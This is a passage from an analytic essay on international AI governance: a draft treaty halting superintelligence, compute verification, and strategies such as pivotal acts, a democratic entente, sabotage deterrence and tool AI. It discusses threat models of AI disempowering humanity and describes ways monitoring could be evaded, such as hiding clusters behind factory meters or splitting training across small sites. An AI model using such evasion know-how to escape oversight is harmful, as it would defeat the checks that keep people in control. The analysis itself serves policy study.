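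A company can't easily escape rules on sales by moving its headquarters. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have customers in California. Rules on training are easier to escape, because a developer could rent a data center in a country without them. An American law could cover what American companies do abroad, and export controls on chips give the US government some influence over where large clusters are built. But the US government would still be unable to regulate a wholly foreign developer with its own chips.

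Government projects may be the most serious exception. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and an American state cannot regulate the federal government's programs. Congress could bind federal agencies, but a government that restricts private companies because it fears powerful AI might exempt its own laboratory for the same reason. Outsiders might not know what that laboratory was building.

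### What access to a large market can do

Europe can influence AI developers mainly by requiring them to follow its rules if they want access to its several hundred million people. The Council of the EU acknowledges that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities, so European officials can't simply inspect the data centers where the training happens.

Companies often follow a strict European rule everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should work well for rules about training, since a developer that trains a model once can't easily make only the European copy safer. Published safety frameworks also spread easily because anyone can read them. Developers can much more easily confine limits on use to one region.

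In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's privacy regulator. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. OpenAI valued the market enough to change its product, but made those changes only where regulators could demand them.

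When Meta published Llama 3.2 in 2024, it instead refused to license the image-interpreting versions to companies and individuals based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. People elsewhere could still download those versions. During the Grok scandal, xAI blocked Grok's public account from making revealing edits for users everywhere, but it blocked some other requests only in places where the images were illegal.

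None of these disputes was about catastrophic risk, and none required a company to give up its most valuable research. They suggest that market access can get companies to add safeguards, but that a company unwilling to add them may leave a region without abandoning the system. Withdrawal protects people in that region from local harms, but not from a system that could disempower everyone from a data center on another continent.

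The threat of exclusion is weakest against a developer that doesn't need to sell its best model. A company could use a new system only for its own research while offering Europeans an older one, and a military laboratory has no customers to lose.

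## International agreements and the states that stay out

A treaty could cover the foreign developers and government laboratories that national laws miss, if the governments responsible for them signed it and complied.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet worried enough to sign it, and they call its numbers best guesses.

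They argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the current frontier in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that another developer would probably reach it within a couple of years. Building a dangerous system might take longer.

### What the draft treaty would require

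The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The rules for training depend on how many operations a run uses.

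| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> of further training for a model older than the treaty | Banned |

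The main ban starts at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold, or about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set it below the level of leading models because nobody can reliably predict what a larger run will produce. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the limit by mid-2025. Many of those have published weights, so the draft is meant only to stop developers from greatly improving them.

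The treaty would also control chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a shared data center and use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster.

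Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership. The draft suggests copying the separate arrangement that lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is outside the main nuclear treaty.

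Limits on chips and training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less computing power. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

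Under the draft, a member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the Executive Council would need to approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each use its own satellites and intelligence agencies to monitor the other and forbidding members to obstruct this monitoring.

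Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent supervised computing power in member countries, unless the members decided to stop that too. A country that worked toward superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, these terms are meant to leave a country worse off outside the treaty than inside it.

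### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They divide enforcement into watching registered chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. If an agreement has to cover smaller and smaller amounts of compute, they expect the first two tasks to remain feasible, but not finding hidden chips.

Inspectors can monitor registered chips by filming the building that houses them, measuring its power use and data traffic, and rerunning some of the work the owner declared to see whether the results match. They can also limit the speed of connections between chips, which makes training impractical but still allows ordinary use, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still have doubts, they can have the facility switched off.

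New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But inspectors would need China's cooperation, because it has an emerging chip industry.

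Finding chips that have already been bought and hidden is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI has used satellite images and public documents to locate the facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

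Smaller clusters are harder to find but take longer to do anything forbidden, as the draft treaty's own estimates show.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Difficulty of finding it | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
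| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

A data center just small enough to escape detection by satellite could therefore break the training ban in little more than a day. The table also conflicts with the treaty's text. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect authorities to still be registering them in the second year.

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Chips normally exchange updates after every step of training, so developers keep them close together. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares its changes with the others. With no loss of efficiency, a hundred 16-chip sites could reach the banned amount in about a week. The draft forbids this method, but inspectors would have to find the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements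 About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could undermine any plan that exempts small clusters from monitoring.

Electricity use could reveal such sites, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households, so they would be hard to hide in an ordinary home. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use that much on average, but most use far less at night. In a sample of larger buildings, only 0.8 percent had demand nearly as steady as an AI cluster's.

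Power companies have already found hidden users of about this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at as many as 4,000 sites. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A careful evader could hide a cluster behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, inspectors would have to visit roughly 30,000 sites a year to catch a network of such clusters, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors visit now. The estimate excludes clusters that generate their own electricity. The draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so a country's own officials would have to make almost all of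 these visits. They could catch a private company, but they would be unlikely to expose a secret project run by their own government.

Research is the hardest activity to check, because a new algorithm doesn't need a large building or a power line. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

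Finished models are also becoming harder to supervise. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up dangerous research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is less safe now that METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Inspectors might also have to check what people use the models for.

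Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The draft relies on an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, so human inspectors would have to work on site until then. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that could back one another up, but concludes that states can't be confident in the technical layers without more research and better infrastructure. It recommends pilot programs, and tests in which experts try to defeat the checks.

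### Why the limits have to fall

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year, the same trend that shortens catch-up time. If it continues, a limit that blocks the same abilities after *t* years is

10<sup>24</sup> / 3<sup>*t*</sup> operations

After four years, the ban would have to start at about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, close to the level that originally needed no approval. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall. Sixteen H100s take two years to reach the banned amount today. To preserve that two-year delay, the treaty could allow only five H100s after one year, fewer than two after two years, and none after three.

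Officials would then have to monitor individual computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were, which is their main reason for wanting to restrict research. Parshall assumes, following earlier modeling, that efficiency would improve by 50 percent a year under such a treaty. At that rate, the limit would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of a little over four.

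Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery, made in secret, could leave the treaty's limits far too high before anyone else knew to lower them.

### How earlier treaties dealt with holdouts and cheats

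The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, offers members peaceful nuclear technology if they accept inspections and don't build weapons. Five countries that already had weapons could keep them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and they built their own weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew, tested a weapon in 2006 and kept its program despite sanctions.

India shows how a country can stay out of an agreement until others stop excluding it. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control such sales. But in 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction after pressure from the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. A large economy that refused to join an AI treaty might similarly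 expect members to want its business again before long.

The nuclear treaty still probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would otherwise have been. Four exceptions in more than half a century is a good record for a treaty whose failures the world can survive. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence built outside their treaty as comparable to a large nuclear war, so by their standard four exceptions to that treaty would be a disaster.

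The Biological Weapons Convention failed differently, because one of its leading members cheated. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 while expanding a secret weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

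The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so suspicions of cheating were hard to confirm or dispel. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet bioweapons program, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. In a stag hunt, believing that others are cheating is reason enough to cheat. Secret AI research would be at least as easy as bioweapons research to pass off as civilian work. The draft treaty therefore offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and forbids members to retaliate against them.

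A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies came to depend on them, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for stopping a technology in advance. But armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Countries that renounced superintelligence might be giving up the most valuable technology ever made. The protocol also doesn't try to prevent anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, whereas an AI treaty would have to prevent both.

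### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

On December 6, Amodei said American companies should not pause AI development on their own. He would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). This is a reasonable position in a stag hunt, but it commits Anthropic to very little, since he thinks the condition is unlikely to be met.

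Amodei's September essay asked the US government to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry criticized the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

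The Chinese government could oppose a plan that would deny China chips and still accept an offer to stop on equal terms. It agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Under the draft treaty, China could buy chips if it joined and accepted inspections. Export controls without such an offer may protect the American lead, but they give China no reason to join an agreement.

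Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He wanted the standards to cover testing, risk assessment, safeguards and human oversight, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲*. He also said developers should not train a model without an extremely strong argument that people can control it. OpenAI resumed frontier training eight days later, which presumably means it believed it had such an argument.

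At the UN, Amodei also called for global cooperation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Security Council could in principle make rules binding on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the council a year earlier that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. So the American government is also an obstacle to a treaty, though Amodei's condition mentions only China.

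Britain has suggested something more modest. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

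Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which helps, but the group's declarations are not legally binding. The four guardrails also set no limit on what developers may build. Still, the compact resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues outline toward their treaty. Governments would first issue joint declarations and share information, then warn one another before large training runs, and agree on limits only after some practice in checking each other's claims.

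### Whether universal enforcement would be too powerful

An organization able to stop every AI developer in the world could itself be dangerous. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide who may own advanced chips, which research is legal and when the restrictions end. China is a one-party state, and either country could have worse leaders in twenty years. They could use the lists of researchers and chip owners against political opponents.

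The two governments could also exempt themselves. The technical body may authorize training above the limit for activities it considers safe, subject only to the council's veto. If the United States and China agreed to abuse this power, no other member could overrule them, and they would then build advanced AI together while everyone else was forbidden to compete. Even ending the ban in good faith could concentrate power. The draft suggests that lifting it might depend on creating a single, globally monitored development project, and whoever ran that project could gain the advantage the treaty had denied to everyone else.

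Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would at least give governments time to decide how to share that control. Altman also warned the Security Council about power ending up with a few people, though he did not propose a halt.

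This reply is convincing if the alternative to a treaty is that one company wins the race. It is less convincing if several developers would reach superintelligence at about the same time and keep one another in check, or if superintelligence is decades away. It also compares the treaty only with an unrestricted race, not with weaker agreements that would concentrate less power but leave more room for holdouts.

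A second reply is that governments already have many of these powers. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, restricts publication of some nuclear research and controls exports of sensitive technology, and these powers have not made it a dictatorship. But nuclear secrecy affects a fairly small field, whereas AI research overlaps with much of computer science. An AI treaty would also have to cover smaller amounts of computing power every year as powerful systems become easier to build, a problem nuclear treaties don't have with nuclear material.

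Treaty writers could also divide the power. They could publish the reasons for decisions, limit inspectors to a narrow set of questions and admit more countries to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues mention chips that lock unless several countries regularly approve their use, so a government that left the treaty could not keep using them. But any veto that protects members from abuse can also be used to shield a government that is cheating. If ten countries had to agree before an inspection, any one of them could block it on that government's behalf.

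The danger of abuse depends heavily on how widely inspectors have to search. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, they can inspect relatively few large buildings and leave almost everyone alone. If research continues until a few chips are enough, effective enforcement would require watching ordinary offices and homes. People who fear a powerful enforcement agency therefore have a reason to prefer an early agreement to a late one, provided it also slows the research that makes small clusters dangerous.

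## Protection without universal agreement

Even a well-designed treaty needs the consent of the governments most able to break it. Some strategies try to avoid needing that consent. A leading developer or a group of countries could prevent others from deploying dangerous systems, or restricted systems could become so good that few people would want unrestricted ones.

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy a very powerful AI system within two years, and believes this would threaten its interests. The rival AI deployment problem is the question of how the government should respond. Its options are acquiescence, agreement and coercion.

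Acquiescence means letting the rival go ahead. States have sometimes done this with dangerous new technology, as when the United States let the Soviet Union develop nuclear weapons rather than attack to stop it. Acquiescence avoids an immediate war, but everyone's safety then depends on the rival's precautions and intentions.

An agreement before deployment would have to settle how the rival will show that it can control the system and what it may use the system for. A hostile government's perfectly obedient system could frighten neighboring countries as much as a disobedient one. Each side would also have to trust the other to keep its word.

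Coercion can start with sanctions and escalate to sabotage and military strikes. Iran's nuclear program has faced all three. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of its centrifuges, and air strikes hit it in 2025. Coercion often delays a determined state without stopping it, and a failed attempt makes a harsher one more tempting. An agreement therefore looks like the least bad response when one is available. The plans for preventing others from deploying are mostly meant for cases where no agreement is available.

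### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He gives destroying all the world's AI chips as an example of its scale.

In the list that MIRI later revised, he explains why the leader would need a powerful system to stop its rivals. They are roughly as capable as it is and don't want to be stopped. If existing tools were enough, it could stop them now. So a developer that has kept its own systems weak can't do this. The leader has to build a system strong enough to kill everyone, make sure that it doesn't, and use it before its rivals have one too. Those rivals are currently only a few months behind.

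Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its design keeps it from melting down. The developer couldn't practice destroying the world's chips, because people would notice the first failed attempt. Yudkowsky would accept a system that completed the task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods are far from meeting even that low standard.

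Destroying chips in another country's data centers would be an attack on that country. Its government might not know whether its military computers were next and might retaliate before finding out.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Companies that learned of it would fear for their own safety and hurry to build a powerful system first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break into other companies' property, and such people would find it hard to trust one another.

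Critch wants humanity to have tools that can disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI companies should be the ones planning to use them. A company that discovers a dangerous ability can demonstrate it to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate it. A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts know about this option but are much more pessimistic about persuading governments.

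Events since 2022 have given Critch some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview helped make the risks of AI undeniable and that many policymakers have become more open to acting. But being open to acting does not yet give them the legal power to stop a developer, let alone a foreign one.

Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests dividing the job among many states and companies. They might, for example, make the internet much more secure and install devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

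Sharing the work would probably frighten other developers less than one company acting alone. But force would still be needed if a country refused to let anyone monitor its computers.

### An entente of democracies

Amodei's strategy relies on countries instead of a single company. In the 2024 version, which Carlsmith quotes, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It then uses military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. Amodei called this an "entente", a diplomatic term for an understanding between friendly states.

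In the June 2026 version, Amodei specifies that members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against hostile AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, but would otherwise keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would start with countries that already agree and admit others willing to meet its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if it doesn't, the coalition should be strong enough to contain whoever stays out.

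Amodei doesn't think the coalition could do this with restricted systems. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that only comparably powerful AI can defend against an adversary's AI-directed drones and cyberattacks. He also fears that recursive self-improvement could make a small lead grow by itself. The coalition must therefore build the kind of system it denies to others, and make it safe while moving fast enough to stay ahead.

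The United States may need a larger lead in AI than it has. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months, so chip controls would have to widen it considerably. He thinks they can, because China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. The slowdown he now wants in American AI development would make that harder unless China slowed down too.

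Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main objection is that the coalition would probably build superintelligence before learning to control it, so it would win the race but lose control of what it built. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an entente in order to prevent misaligned power-seeking. A lead reduces that danger only if the coalition uses some of it to work on safety.

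The risk of war comes from what the coalition's rivals expect it to do with its lead. Amodei worries that a country with powerful AI might find another's nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He offers this as a reason for democracies not to rely on nuclear deterrence, but a Chinese or Russian planner could reason the same way about the coalition. The most dangerous time might be shortly before the coalition's victory became certain, since that would be a rival's last chance to prevent it. Carlsmith notes a similar plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win, but China might act before then.

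The United States could try to reassure its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest explain why such a promise would be hard to believe, even if the government's leaders and intentions stayed the same. Once a government had overwhelming superiority, a penalty that deters it today might seem trivial. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it.

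But a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy its enemies. Suppose the rival thinks each of these three things has a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. It then puts the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. If American promises and safeguards reduce the third probability to 20 percent, the chance of all three falls to 5 percent, which might be too low to justify a nuclear war. Patell and Guest also discuss making an attack physically difficult or impossible, but the most effective ways of doing so may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

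Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, raises a different objection, that inspectors need to see what is happening where the risks are, but a closed coalition mostly gives them access to friendly countries. The nuclear inspection system, by contrast, was designed to cover rivals too. Ryan also argues that countries are less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. He concedes that arms-control inspections are hard to agree on even with broad participation, citing the failure of talks on biological weapons inspections in 2001.

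An imposed system has one practical advantage over a shared one. Under a treaty, a country would have to convince inspectors that a stronger model was safe before training it. Carlsmith points out that this could mean revealing secret training methods to people who might pass them to a rival. A coalition that decides for itself when to proceed faces much less of this risk, but it concentrates power, as a global enforcement agency would.

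Denying access to an AI system can be quick. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came the day after Amodei published his essay, but it covered foreign users in general rather than just adversaries, so it was hardly an example of sharing within a coalition. It also worked only because Anthropic still controlled the models, which would not be true if their weights were open.

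### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that doesn't require any state to win the AI race. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They can begin with covert cyberattacks, move on to open ones and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. This threat is meant to deter every major power from trying. The proposal also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who may be harder to deter than states.

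For this strategy, a state needs spies good enough to learn what its rivals are building, and a reliable way to damage it. The leader doesn't have to possess a superintelligence while denying it to others, but a state must keep its own AI strong enough for its cyberattacks to get past its rivals' defenses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence also tends to slow every side down, whereas a race speeds them up. Carlsmith considers it a serious advantage that deterrence grows out of existing rivalries and doesn't need a new international body.

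However, he thinks deterrence by sabotage looks dangerously unstable, because it stops working if states learn to protect their projects. For example, suppose a project needs twelve months without a successful attack. If its rivals have a 20 percent chance of disrupting it each month, it has a 7 percent chance of finishing. If better defenses cut the monthly risk to 2 percent, its chance of finishing rises to 78 percent.

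The rivals would then have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if covert sabotage became infeasible, deterrence would depend entirely on missile threats, which would be dangerously unstable. A state could also start a war by mistake, if it bombed a data center that was only serving customers or took an ordinary equipment failure for an attack. Nobody has defined exactly which AI projects would justify an attack, and any definition would be hard to apply from outside.

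States could reduce the instability by agreeing in advance. Carlsmith suggests they might deliberately build approved data centers in places where other countries could attack them if the agreement broke down. This would give each side some insurance against cheating, but would do little about secret research on better algorithms.

### Restricted systems that people prefer

The gentler strategy is to make restricted systems attractive enough that few people want anything else. A developer or customer will choose a restricted system voluntarily if its advantages outweigh its lost usefulness. Those advantages might include greater reliability, less legal liability or cheaper insurance.

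For example, suppose a company worth $300 million would lose $5 million a year by using a restricted system. The unrestricted system adds a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $2 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would choose the restricted system. But it can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss from an accident is $3 million a year, which is less than $5 million, and it chooses the unrestricted system. If the law required full insurance, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year for the extra risk, and the restricted system would be cheaper.

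Like liability, insurance works only for accidents whose damage somebody can pay for, not for the permanent loss of human control. Many companies also wouldn't buy such expensive insurance unless they had to, so the strategy would still depend partly on law.

One candidate for voluntary adoption is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals or acting on its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would not commit itself to its favorite theory. To estimate whether an action would cause harm, it would add up the answers of all its theories, weighted by how probable each one is:

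P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a developer gives a 90 percent probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and a 10 percent probability to a theory on which the chance is 20 percent. The overall risk is about 2.1 percent. If the developer blocks any action with a risk above 1 percent, it blocks this one, even though the risk is below that limit on the more probable theory.

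Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail that checks the actions of ordinary AI agents. Its honest estimates of uncertainty would be useful to a hospital or an engineering firm. But a guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners have installed it. A system that answers questions is also quite easy to turn into one that acts. A short program can query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result back and repeat the process.

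The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, has a broader proposal that he calls "tool AI". He wants developers to avoid systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, though a system could still have one or two of these. A very capable protein-design system would be acceptable if it did nothing else, and so would a general assistant that waited for instructions. Aguirre doesn't expect preference alone to achieve this, so he also proposes heavier legal liability for systems that combine all three, and technical controls on chips, such as limits on their speed and on which other chips they can connect to.

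Carlsmith agrees that narrower, less autonomous systems could provide many of the benefits people want from AI, but he guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than advocates of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope. An agent that takes five seconds per step would finish a 200-step computer task in about 17 minutes. If a person had to spend a minute approving each step, the task would take more than three and a half hours. The developer could require approval only for important steps, but then it would have to trust the system, or another one, to recognize them.

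Removing a dangerous ability without removing useful ones is also difficult. Yudkowsky says developers can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns from driving red cars will work for blue ones. This comparison is too pessimistic for abilities with less in common, such as protein design and political persuasion. It fits hacking and programming much better, as Moonshot's modest success in removing hacking ability suggests.

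Carlsmith doubts that tool AI could be permanent. He expects the restrictions to become harder to maintain, and thinks that giving up the main benefits of superintelligence forever could itself be a catastrophe. He sees tool AI as a stage that could give people time to learn how to build stronger systems safely.

Removing capabilities may reduce a system's value only slightly on average but greatly for a few users. Suppose a developer removes hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and 99 organizations lose 1 percent of the system's value while one loses 90 percent. The average loss is still less than 2 percent. The last organization might be an intelligence agency, a criminal group or a company that wants to dominate its industry. It values the system for the abilities the developer removed, so better reliability or cheaper insurance won't persuade it to accept the restricted version.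 If each of ten capable developers has an independent 5 percent chance of having such aims, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one does.

Attractive restricted systems would still weaken that holdout. If ordinary customers have no reason to buy its product, it has to pay for chips and researchers from its own reserves. Few private companies could afford that for long at the frontier, though a government could. The protection would also fade as the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell.

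### Which strategies still need everyone

Most of these strategies remove the need for every developer's consent but still need every capable developer to be restricted.

| Strategy | How it deals with a holdout | Does every other capable developer still have to be restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Destroys its ability to build a dangerous system | Yes, by force |
| Entente | Denies it chips, offers it benefits, then contains it | Yes, unless the coalition can withstand its attack |
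| Deterrence by sabotage | Threatens or damages its project | Yes, by threat |
| Scientist AI or tool AI | Offers it a product it may prefer | Yes, by preference |
| Defense and adaptation | Limits the harm its system can do | No |

In the first three cases, a single holdout that nobody stops can still cause the harm everyone else avoided. A pivotal act has to reach every chip that could be used to cause that harm. Under mutual sabotage, a state that hides its project from foreign spies is as dangerous as one that secretly breaks a treaty. The entente is a partial exception, because its members could survive some attacks they failed to prevent.

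Only defense and adaptation remove the need for universal adoption, because they make an AI system survivable even if its developer rejects the restrictions. Scientist AI could help researchers find better defenses, even if that developer never used it.

The strategies also work better together. In the earlier case, ten unrestricted developers each pose an independent 10 percent risk. If eight of them switch to restricted systems because they prefer them, the total risk falls from 65 to 19 percent. If better defenses then halve the risk from each of the other two, the total falls to just under 10 percent, even though those two never agreed to restrict their systems. But if a single unrestricted system could overpower every defense, the eight developers' choice would hardly change the outcome, and someone would still have to stop the last two.
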